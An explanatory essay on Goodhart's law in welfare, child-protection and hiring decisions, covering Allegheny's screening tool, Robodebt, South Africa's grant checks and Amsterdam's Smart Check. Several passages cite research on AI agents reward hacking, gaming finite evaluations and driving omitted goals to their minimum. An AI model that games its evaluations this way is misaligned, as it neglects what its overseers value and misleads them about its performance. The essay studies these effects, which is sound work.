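# Goodhart's law in public decisions: what happens when welfare and hiring systems optimise a proxy

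## What is Goodhart's law, and how does a public decision come to rest on a proxy?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it to make decisions. It began in the 1970s as a remark about monetary policy. People now apply it to school tests, hospital targets and the scores governments use to decide whom to investigate and whom to help. These scores are proxies. An agency can seldom measure need or honesty directly, so it records something related and ranks people on that.

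When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator or close the report. The goal is to keep the child safe. Since August 2016, the screener has also had a score from 1 to 20, produced by a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool from county records about the people named in the report. The model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, which is narrower than whether the child is safe (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A database can record a court order, but it misses much of what happens to a child at home. Removal is easy to confuse with harm, and the county's public guide, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm".

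### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen, and told a conference in Sydney that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he grants that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened the relationships anyway, and calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He also writes that the authorities who set a target want to be seen to hit it, so they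 may change their own behaviour or look away when others manipulate the figures, a point most later versions of the law omit.

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples is an employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff rushed the interviews. When managers rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. The service got worse, even if the count of placements was accurate. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

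The best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities, and adapts a sentence that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Her slogan is more sweeping than Goodhart's version, because it replaces "will tend to" with "ceases". It also omits the detail needed to test it. To check Goodhart's claim, a researcher can compare a correlation before and after an authority starts to act on it. To check Campbell's, the researcher has to look at the work itself, because the figures may be fine. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) suggest that the term is now used so widely that its meaning is ambiguous, and they split it into four variants, some of which can occur without cheating.

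### How an agency builds a score

An agency usually starts with more than one goal. A child-protection office wants to find children in danger and also to leave safe families alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites research on American housing vouchers in which the priority rules mixed old ideas about the "deserving poor" with local ties and health needs, and nobody had formally specified which housing outcomes the vouchers should produce. Someone has to decide which of these aims count and how much, and no amount of data can settle that choice.

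The agency then needs a label, the recorded outcome that stands for the goal in past cases. The choice depends heavily on which data already exist, and most institutions collect data to run their own operations. American hospitals, for instance, keep detailed records for billing insurers. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they pick a label. They tried to satisfy five criteria: validity (whether the label captures the intended concept), simplicity, predictability, portability to other settings and the resources required. When a candidate label proved too hard to predict, some swapped it for another. This is sensible engineering, but it can lead a project to predict whatever is predictable instead of what the programme is for.

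Allegheny County has changed its label once. The first version of its tool combined the removal model with a second model, which predicted whether a child whose report the county had closed would be the subject of another report within two years. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain why the designers dropped the second model in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the methodology report for version 2. Repeat reports had a weaker link to serious abuse, and a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept phoning. Reporting was also the most racially disproportionate stage of the process, so a model of future reports overrepresented Black children. Dropping the model meant judging these distortions less acceptable than those of the removal model.

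With a label in hand, the agency gathers past cases and settles on a formula. There are several kinds:

- In a **hand-written rule**, an official states the condition outright. A Dutch system of the mid-2000s looked for benefit fraud by comparing a home's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there.
- A **points formula** adds up weights that people have chosen, so many points for each answer on a form.
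- In a **trained model**, a computer sets the weights, picking those that best reproduce the label in past cases.
- A **language model**, software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can read case notes and return a rating without any explicit formula. Officials steer it with written instructions.

Newspapers and ministries may call any of these "AI". Zajko (2023) argues in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* that the technique often matters less than what the designers optimised the system for. Goodhart's law doesn't require machine learning, since a points formula on paper can also rest on a bad proxy.

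Allegheny's tool is a trained model. Its designers started with 451 variables, and the fitting method kept 126. They tuned the model to maximise the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. The model's AUC was 76%, where a coin toss would get 50%. In choosing between methods, the designers also looked at accuracy among the highest-risk families and at whether the model was equally accurate for Black and non-Black children (74% and 77%). Deciding what counts as a good fit is therefore another value judgement. The 76% measures agreement with court orders, which are the proxy. A model's construct validity is how well it captures what it is supposed to capture. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model can pass a test against the proxy by predicting the proxy accurately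 and still be wrong about the goal.

A score affects decisions only once someone sets a threshold for acting on it. Liu and colleagues say the threshold usually comes from either the budget or a weighing of the two possible errors. Suppose a needless investigation does harm *c*, a missed case does harm *m*, and an investigation reliably prevents the harm of a missed case. Investigating is then worthwhile when the risk *p* satisfies *p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which puts the threshold at *c* / (*c* + *m*). An agency that thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless investigation should use a threshold of 10%, and one that thinks them equally bad should use 50%, but the model can't be used to determine which agency is right.

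In Allegheny, investigation is the default when a report scores above 17 and includes a child of 16 or younger. Each score covers a twentieth of past child records, so the threshold corresponds to a share of the caseload rather than a particular level of danger. It covers 24% of reports, partly because each report takes the score of its highest-scoring child. The county recommends closing the report without investigation in only 4% of cases.

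In the last step, a person acts on the score. An Allegheny supervisor can override the default but has to justify the override in writing, so the rule also places a burden on anyone who disagrees with the default. It is unclear how much scores influence people in practice. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) drew on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away as too dependent on history and lacking context, and they seldom changed their decision to match.

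### Selective labels and feedback

The Allegheny designers had 82,211 records of reported children from 2010 to 2014, and built the model on the 45,801 records of children whom the county had investigated. For the other 36,410, we can learn little from the lack of a removal order, because the county did not investigate. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where the outcome is known only for the people an earlier decision selected.

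An invented example shows how the problem can reinforce itself. A benefits office serves two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 claims, of which 100 contain an error. The office can check 200 claims a year and, out of habit, checks 150 in North and 50 in South. It finds 15 errors in North and 5 in South. An analyst then trains a model on all 2,000 claims, treating every unchecked claim as correct. The recorded error rate is 1.5% in North and 0.5% in South, so the model gives claims from North higher scores. The next year the office makes all 200 checks in North and finds 20 errors there and none in South. The model appears to have been right, even though the districts have the same true error rate, and the results of the checks it directed become its next training data.

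The analyst could have used only the checked claims, which give 15 out of 150 and 5 out of 50, or 10% in both districts. For this to work, inspectors must not have picked claims on a hunch that the file does not record, or the checked claims will differ from the rest. Every kind of claim must also have some chance of being checked. By the second year, claims in South have no such chance, so there are no checked claims there to learn from.

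The earlier decision can also change the outcome itself. A family may do well because it received help after an investigation, but a model trained on its record will rate similar families as low-risk. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) writes the quantity a screener needs as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome Y if the agency stays away, given the facts X in the file. Under the same two conditions, it equals the average outcome among similar people whom the agency did leave alone. By this standard, Allegheny's change of label involved a trade-off. The model it dropped had learned from children whom the county did not investigate but predicted a poor label, while the model it kept has a better label but learned only from investigated children. The kept model therefore estimates the chance of removal given an investigation.

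Analysts can now ask a language model to write the risk model for them, but the code can easily omit the effect of past decisions. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the prompt gave no hint, only 23% of responses on child welfare and 2% of those on health care from the five newest models available in September 2026 dealt with this effect, against 78% on employment. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't fix it. Adding a fairly simple description of how decisions affect outcomes fixed nearly all of this in the newest models, but the analyst has to know to write it. Many analysts may not catch the omission either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert analysts followed their AI assistant's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of design choices.

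### Three failures under one name

People use "Goodhart" to mean at least three different things. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, separates the problem of specifying metrics that relate closely to the goal from that of keeping them sound once they are in use. To tell these problems apart, it helps to imagine that the agency computes its number and then locks it in a drawer.

If a number fails to match the goal even when nobody is using it to make decisions, it is a wrong proxy. Strictly speaking, Goodhart's sentence does not cover this case, because there was never a regularity to collapse. Comparing the number with an independent measure of the goal can reveal the mismatch, and the remedy is to use a different label.

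A proxy has broken under pressure if it would have remained a sound measure had nobody acted on it, but became unreliable once the agency used it. Claimants may learn which answers score well, or officials may favour the cases that improve their figures. Showing this requires data from before and after the agency began to act on the number. Switching to a better proxy may not help for long, since the new one will come under the same pressure.

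Other failures have nothing to do with optimisation. A programming mistake, a demand for money with no legal basis or a refusal to give reasons would be wrong even if the agency could measure its goal perfectly. Zajko thinks critics often blame AI for problems in welfare administration that long predate it, such as suspicion of claimants and opaque, punitive decisions. The remedy for such failures is a correction or a court case, and redesigning the metric would not fix them.

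Vaithianathan and colleagues worry that their own tool, which was trained on removals, may predict how the system responds to a family rather than the danger to the child. To check, they compared the scores with hospital records. The odds of a hospital visit for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports, so the score carries some information about harm. It carries less for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89). They also used cancer as a placebo, since a maltreatment score should not predict it. Across all children, the link was weak and could have been chance. Among non-Black children, though, the ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly above the 1.60 for injuries classed as abusive. This suggests that the score also picks up something other than maltreatment, perhaps how readily a family uses the hospital. All these reports date from before August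 2016, when the county began using the tool. The comparison can therefore help show whether removal was a wrong proxy from the start, but not whether the link has held since the county began sending an investigator by default for scores above 17.

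## Why can optimising a proxy miss the goal even when nobody cheats?

Claimants who learn how a score works may change their answers, but a score can also fail when everybody behaves exactly as before. An agency that acts only on the highest scores is picking out unusual cases, and the link between proxy and goal may be weaker among them than in the population as a whole. Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants:

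- Regressional: every imperfect proxy contains some error, so people with high scores tend to have high errors too. A council offers intensive support to the families who made the most emergency calls last year, and some of them had simply had a bad year.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. A housing office works out how overcrowding rises with household size from families of two to six, then gives top priority to an address with fourteen residents, which turns out to be a hostel.
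- Causal: the agency changes the proxy directly and the goal doesn't follow. Tenants who take a budgeting course have fewer arrears, so the landlord makes the course compulsory. Attendance rises but arrears don't fall, because the tenants who used to sign up were already good with money.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, respond to the measure. Job applicants copy phrases from the advertisement into their CVs because they expect software to look for them.

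The regressional and extremal variants are easier to investigate because they require only selection. A researcher can find them before the agency uses the proxy, by comparing the proxy with the goal both among the highest scorers and across everyone. The causal variant appears only once the agency intervenes.

### How much a noisy score costs

Suppose an agency wants to help the people in greatest need, and its proxy is a score equal to a person's true need plus a random error. Need and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of 2, and its correlation with need is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Because need and error contribute equally to that variance, the best estimate of someone's need is half their score.

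With perfect measurement, the 5% of people selected as neediest would average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in need. Selecting the top 5% on the proxy multiplies that figure by the correlation between the proxy and need, which gives 1.46. For the top 0.1%, the average would be 3.37 with perfect measurement and is 2.38 with the proxy. Being more selective therefore still picks needier people on average, but the shortfall grows from 0.60 to 0.99 standard deviations, staying at 29% of what perfect measurement would achieve.

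Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect cannot be avoided. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat: "just use Bayes!" The two claims are compatible, because Bayes' theorem can correct an estimate of need without changing who is selected. In the example of need scores, the top 5% have an average score of 2.92 and an average need of 1.46, so an official who reads the scores literally will expect twice the actual need. Using Bayes' theorem to halve every score corrects that expectation but leaves everyone in the same order. The order changes only if the agency knows that some scores are noisier than others, perhaps because some files are nearly empty.

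Selection also weakens the correlation between proxy and need among the people selected, even if the proxy itself has not changed. Their scores are similar, so differences in score explain less of the remaining variation in need. The correlation is only about 0.35 among the top 5% and about 0.25 among the top 0.1%. An agency that follows up only the people it selected could therefore wrongly conclude that its proxy had broken down under pressure.

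### When the error has a heavy tail

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus independent error, and examines the effect of selecting an ever smaller share of people from the top. With normally distributed errors, it finds only a very weak version of the law, in which the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers falls towards zero extremely slowly.

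The result changes when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible. In a normal distribution, an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. In a power law, the standard example of a heavy tail, doubling the size of the error always divides its probability by the same number, which is less than six in one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot.

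A very high score can come from an exceptionally high goal value, an exceptionally large error, or fairly high values of both. If both are normally distributed, two fairly high values are much more likely than one extreme value, so top scorers usually have a good deal of what the agency is looking for. But if the error has a heavier tail than the goal value, an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error, and the agency can learn almost nothing about the goal from the score.

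For example, an imaginary benefits office might rank 10,000 claims by the gap between the income each claimant declared and the income in tax records. In 1,000 of the claims, the claimant has under-declared by between £100 and £500 a month, spread evenly across that range. The gap is accurate to within £20, except in 20 claims where the computer has matched the claimant to a stranger with the same name and added £2,000 to the gap. These errors are unrelated to whether a claimant under-declared, so about two of the 20 claimants have also done so.

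| Claims the office checks | Claimants who under-declared | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 largest gaps | 982 | 98% |
| 100 largest gaps | 82 | 82% |
| 20 largest gaps | 2 | 10% |

At the strictest threshold, the office does no better than if it had picked claims at random. Yet the overall correlation between the gap and the true under-declaration is about 0.73, slightly higher than in the normal example, where stricter selection always helped. An agency therefore can't tell which situation it is in from a single correlation for the whole caseload.

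El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a goal with an upper and lower limit and an error that follows a power law. As selection tightens, the average goal among the selected rises, then falls back to the average for the whole population. The proxy and the goal also become negatively correlated among top scorers. People with low goal values need larger errors to pass a high threshold, and under a power law, people who need larger errors tend to overshoot by more. Suppose the threshold is 3 and errors overshoot by half of what is needed, on average. A person with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 2 and, if they pass, scores 4 on average. A person with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 3 and, if they pass, scores 4.5 on average, so among those who pass, the person with the lower goal value tends to rank higher.

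If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy instead becomes more reliable at the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb that selecting a share of cases smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. By this rule, an agency should select at least about half of all cases if the correlation is 0.9, and would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1%. These figures apply to heavy-tailed errors, not normal ones.

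In public data, heavy tails are most likely where a record has no natural upper limit, as with sums of money, counts of events and matches between databases. A program that reads CVs might misread a start date of 2011 as 1911 and credit an applicant with more than a century of experience. A form that gives a few points per answer is safer in this respect because one wrong tick can change the total by only a few points.

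The assumption that the error is independent of the goal is harder to defend, because people in chaotic circumstances may have both more need and worse records. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, they find that the correlation between proxy and goal still fades among the top scores, but the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign case. The condition on the variances excludes one kind of wrong proxy, one that was negatively related to the goal from the start. In their heavy-tailed example, where large errors tend to accompany low goal values, harder selection drives the goal to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random.

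How often this happens in practice is an open question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of the tails in real applications. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) offers a partial check. An agency can't observe the error, but it can plot its scores, and if these have a light tail, the error probably does too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can predict when a proxy will fail for general-purpose AI. A benefits office is better placed because it can investigate a sample of its highest-scoring claims before relying on the ranking.

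El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and the people it affects can produce heavy-tailed errors. They simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how habit-forming its content is. Across 100,000 possible settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. They acknowledge that such a simple example is not compelling evidence.

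### When the objective leaves something out

Although ranking people does not in itself change them, agencies also divide up staff time and money, and a proxy can do harm by drawing these resources away from whatever it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a human who gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world the human values. The human wants more of every valued attribute, but limited resources prevent them all from rising together.

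They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value, even without malice or misunderstanding. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources for something in its objective, so the state would not be final.

Their worked example is a recommender system, but the same arithmetic applies to a benefits office. Suppose the office gives equal weight to its scores for four things: speed, the number of claims it closes, accuracy, and help for people who struggle with the form. No score can fall below zero, and because staff time is limited, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Each further gain in one score therefore takes more staff time than the last. The office starts with 1 for speed, 1 for closures, 7 for accuracy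 and 7 for help, a total of 16.

The ministry now judges the office on speed and closures alone. As staff shift their time, the office reaches 5 on everything, and the total rises to 20, the highest possible. If staff keep shifting their time until accuracy and help fall to zero, speed and closures reach 7.1 each, and the total drops to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, but the service first improves and then becomes worse than it was at the start. A ministry that evaluated the policy halfway through would have called it a success.

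Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't always a loss, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. They can guarantee harm only under two further conditions. First, roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough for the loss to outweigh the gains.

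Public programmes meet some of these assumptions better than others. Caseworker hours and care budgets are shared, although an office that wastes resources can improve in every respect for a while. The law often limits the damage by requiring a minimum of important things, such as care, but it seldom does so for courtesy and patience. The assumption of relentless optimisation towards a fixed target fits worst, since ministries revise their targets and staff ignore some of them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a flawed proxy can still be useful if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise show that the human can gain by regularly updating the objective, or by having the robot hold the omitted attributes constant.

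A proxy that includes everything people value can still miss the goal if it gives those things the wrong weights. Neth, whose *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) also examines when maximising a proxy does harm, objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies with something missing. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and therefore study complete proxies with the wrong weights. They imagine a restaurant whose AI manager optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With some weightings, it will sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

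Suppose the ministry's formula for the benefits office includes all four aims but gives speed and closures a weight of 7 each, and accuracy and help a weight of 1 each. The office that maximises this formula ends with 7 for speed, 7 for closures, 1 for accuracy and 1 for help. The total is 16, which is better than the 14.1 it gets when the formula omits two aims but no better than where it began. Including all four aims does ensure that the office ends up where it can't improve one without giving up some of another. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that harmful weightings exist and don't estimate how likely an agency is to choose one.

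### When people are paid to hit the measure

Economists reached a similar conclusion about human workers three decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of what the tests covered.

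In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them. The worker has limited attention, and an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. The work is worthless without the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, because they don't mind it or even enjoy it. Under these assumptions, the best contract is a fixed wage. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, makes that task pay better per hour, so the worker moves all their attention to it. With a fixed wage, the worker has no financial reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks.

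This is an extreme case, and they also give a more general formula for the teachers. Whether a bonus is worthwhile depends on the sign of

*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on tested skills, *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on untested ones, and *k* is the amount of untested effort that each extra unit of tested effort displaces. If the two kinds of teaching compete for time, *k* is positive and the case for a bonus weakens. If they help each other, perhaps because children who read fluently are easier to teach to think, *k* is negative and the bonus does good in both areas. The argument between supporters and opponents of test-based pay is therefore partly about the sign and size of *k*, which is a question for evidence.

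*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends the model to AI agents with any number of tasks. Each agent has a number λ between 0 and 1 for how far the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives its behaviour. The agent weights each quality the evaluation omits at (1 − λ) times its true value, and adds a reward for each quality the evaluation covers. Whenever λ is above zero, the agent puts less effort into the omitted qualities than the designer would want, or at best the same amount. The same mathematics would apply to a conscientious caseworker with a low λ, who would neglect the unmeasured parts of the job only slightly.

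Much public work fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumptions well. Attention is scarce, much of what matters is hard to measure, and many people in care or teaching would do some of the work without a bonus. Most of them also draw a fixed salary, which is the best arrangement in the model under these conditions. But an agency can recreate the incentive without changing anyone's pay. Staff in Campbell's employment office responded to how managers rated them, and a promotion or an unfavourable league table can have the same effect as a bonus. The model fits contractors more directly, because an agency that pays a firm for each completed assessment has set a piece rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who use piece rates often also check quality carefully, which is difficult for an agency that adopted the proxy because it couldn't measure quality.

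## Why do benefit-checking systems flag people who did nothing wrong?

Every benefit system overpays some people, whether because they lied, they misread a form or an official made a mistake. Agencies look for these overpayments in records collected for other purposes, such as tax returns and bank statements. A discrepancy between two records is a good reason to ask the claimant about it. Governments in Australia and South Africa went further and decided cases from the records alone, which they could do without a trained model.

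### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. Australian law sets unemployment benefit by what a person earns each fortnight, and claimants had to report those earnings as they went along. A computer compared their reports with the annual figures that employers had given the tax office, and where the two disagreed, the government asked the claimant to explain. If the claimant didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the computer spread the annual earnings evenly over the fortnights and used those averages to calculate a debt.

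Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her annual earnings are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the figures simple, say the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only A$50, so she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although she told the truth and received the right amount. A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid it while claiming the full benefit for 13 of them, really does owe A$5,850. Both earned the same annual total, so nobody can tell from the tax record which of them was overpaid.

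Averaging gives the right answer only if earnings are steady. People who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year seldom have steady earnings, so averaging was least reliable for the people the government used it on.

The Australian government raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In November 2019, it conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, and the next year it promised refunds. It settled a class action for a further A$112 million, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

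Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into Robodebt, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her July 2023 report. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not say that the law would have to change. Claimants had to disprove debts that the government should have had to prove. Defenders of the scheme pointed out that claimants could always correct the figures and that officials had used averaging for decades. Before Robodebt, however, officials had mostly used it only after trying to get the real figures from the claimant or the employer.

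The averaged figure was a wrong proxy for people's fortnightly earnings, and would have misstated them even if the government had never used it. The same flaw made its use illegal, because entitlement in law depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. The government also misused the figure by going ahead after the lawyers' warning. None of these failures depended on claimants changing their behaviour.

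### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults the pandemic had left without work. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people aged 18 to 59 with a monthly income of R624 or less. Under rules that took effect in April 2022, the social security agency tested for need in two ways. It looked for applicants' names in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and it asked the banks how much money had come into each applicant's account that month. If the two results conflicted, the agency relied on the bank's.

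Deposits above the limit led to a refusal, whatever their source. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf. The check can also miss real income, since wages paid in cash may never reach an account. South Africa treated all deposits in a single month as income, whereas Australia had spread a year of uneven earnings evenly across the year.

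Two civil society organisations challenged the rules. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the North Gauteng High Court held that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work or investments, and that financial support counts only if the person has a right to it. He found the bank check and the database check unreasonable. By then both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the state did not update them regularly.

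The number of people the checks wrongly excluded is harder to establish. The applicants cited a 2021 research estimate that 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million, were excluded because the employment data was one to two years old. That estimate was calculated from the age of the data and the rate at which people change jobs, and it predates the 2022 rules. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and ended all applications on paper or in person, so the bank check can't account for the whole fall.

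The state's defence is worth considering, because a grant on this scale attracts fraud. The Department of Social Development called bank verification "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for establishing applicants' means, Daily Maverick (2026) reports. The National Treasury told the High Court that no other method was as reliable, and that the people approved this way would clearly be the neediest. It also warned that excluding loans and gifts from the definition of income could raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year. The judge agreed that a large public programme needs safeguards.

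Even if everyone who passes the bank check is poor, the check may still refuse millions of people who are just as poor. The applicants complained about these wrongful refusals, while the Treasury's argument is about wrongful payments. The Treasury said appeals would correct the refusals, but the rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, so a person whose account held someone else's money had no way to prove it. When the case went to a higher court on appeal, the applicants put wrongful exclusions at 33% and rejected appeals at 99%, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. Because applicants couldn't submit new evidence, the high rejection rate is weak evidence that the first decisions were sound.

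The deposit total was the wrong proxy for need from the start. The judge also found that the state kept using the checks to reduce the number of recipients. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but had budgeted for 10.5 million. If he is right about the motive, the state also misused the check, which was an effective way to stay within budget. The Treasury denied any ulterior purpose. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

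### When errors are rare, most flags are wrong

A trained model avoids the crudest of these mistakes because it can weigh many facts about a claim, and because agencies generally use it to choose whom to check, while an official decides whether the claim is wrong. It can still flag far more innocent people than guilty ones when the base rate, the share of all claims that are actually wrong, is low.

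Take 10,000 claims, of which 3% are wrong. A model catches 80% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Four out of five flagged people have done nothing wrong. The model makes mistakes with only a tenth of correct claims, but there are 32 correct claims for every wrong one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of wrong claims the model catches and *f* the share of correct claims it flags, the proportion of flags that are right is

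*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

which here is about 20%. For half the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall from 10% to about 2.5%. If 20% of claims were wrong, the original model would be right about two-thirds of the people it flagged, without any improvement in the model itself.

An agency can fairly reply that checking 1,210 claims at random would find only about 36 wrong ones, so using the model finds nearly seven times as many errors for the same number of checks. But 970 of the investigations it prompts are needless, so checking the flagged claims is worthwhile only if a missed error does, on average, more than four times as much harm as a needless investigation. That is more likely if the investigation is a letter asking for one document than if it is an unannounced home visit.

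This arithmetic does not depend on Goodhart's law and would hold even with a perfect label and no pressure on anybody. The failure comes when an agency misuses a flag by treating it as a sign of guilt or by stopping someone's money because of it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 and tried hard to make it fair. The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after its officials, using risk profiles built by an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud.

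When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted an algorithm called Smart Check to do the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year.

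The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled each application as "investigation-worthy" or not, and the label covered paperwork errors as well as fraud. City officials admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that tested the model with the city's help. The model calculated a score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and anyone who scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature contributes to the score.

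The training data was a poor match for the applications the model would screen. More than half of the past investigations were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. For a rough calculation, suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of ordinary applications are investigation-worthy, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. In the training data, a score at the 0.56 threshold means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 gives the odds among ordinary applications, which are about 0.1. An application at the threshold would therefore have about a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy, rather than 56%.

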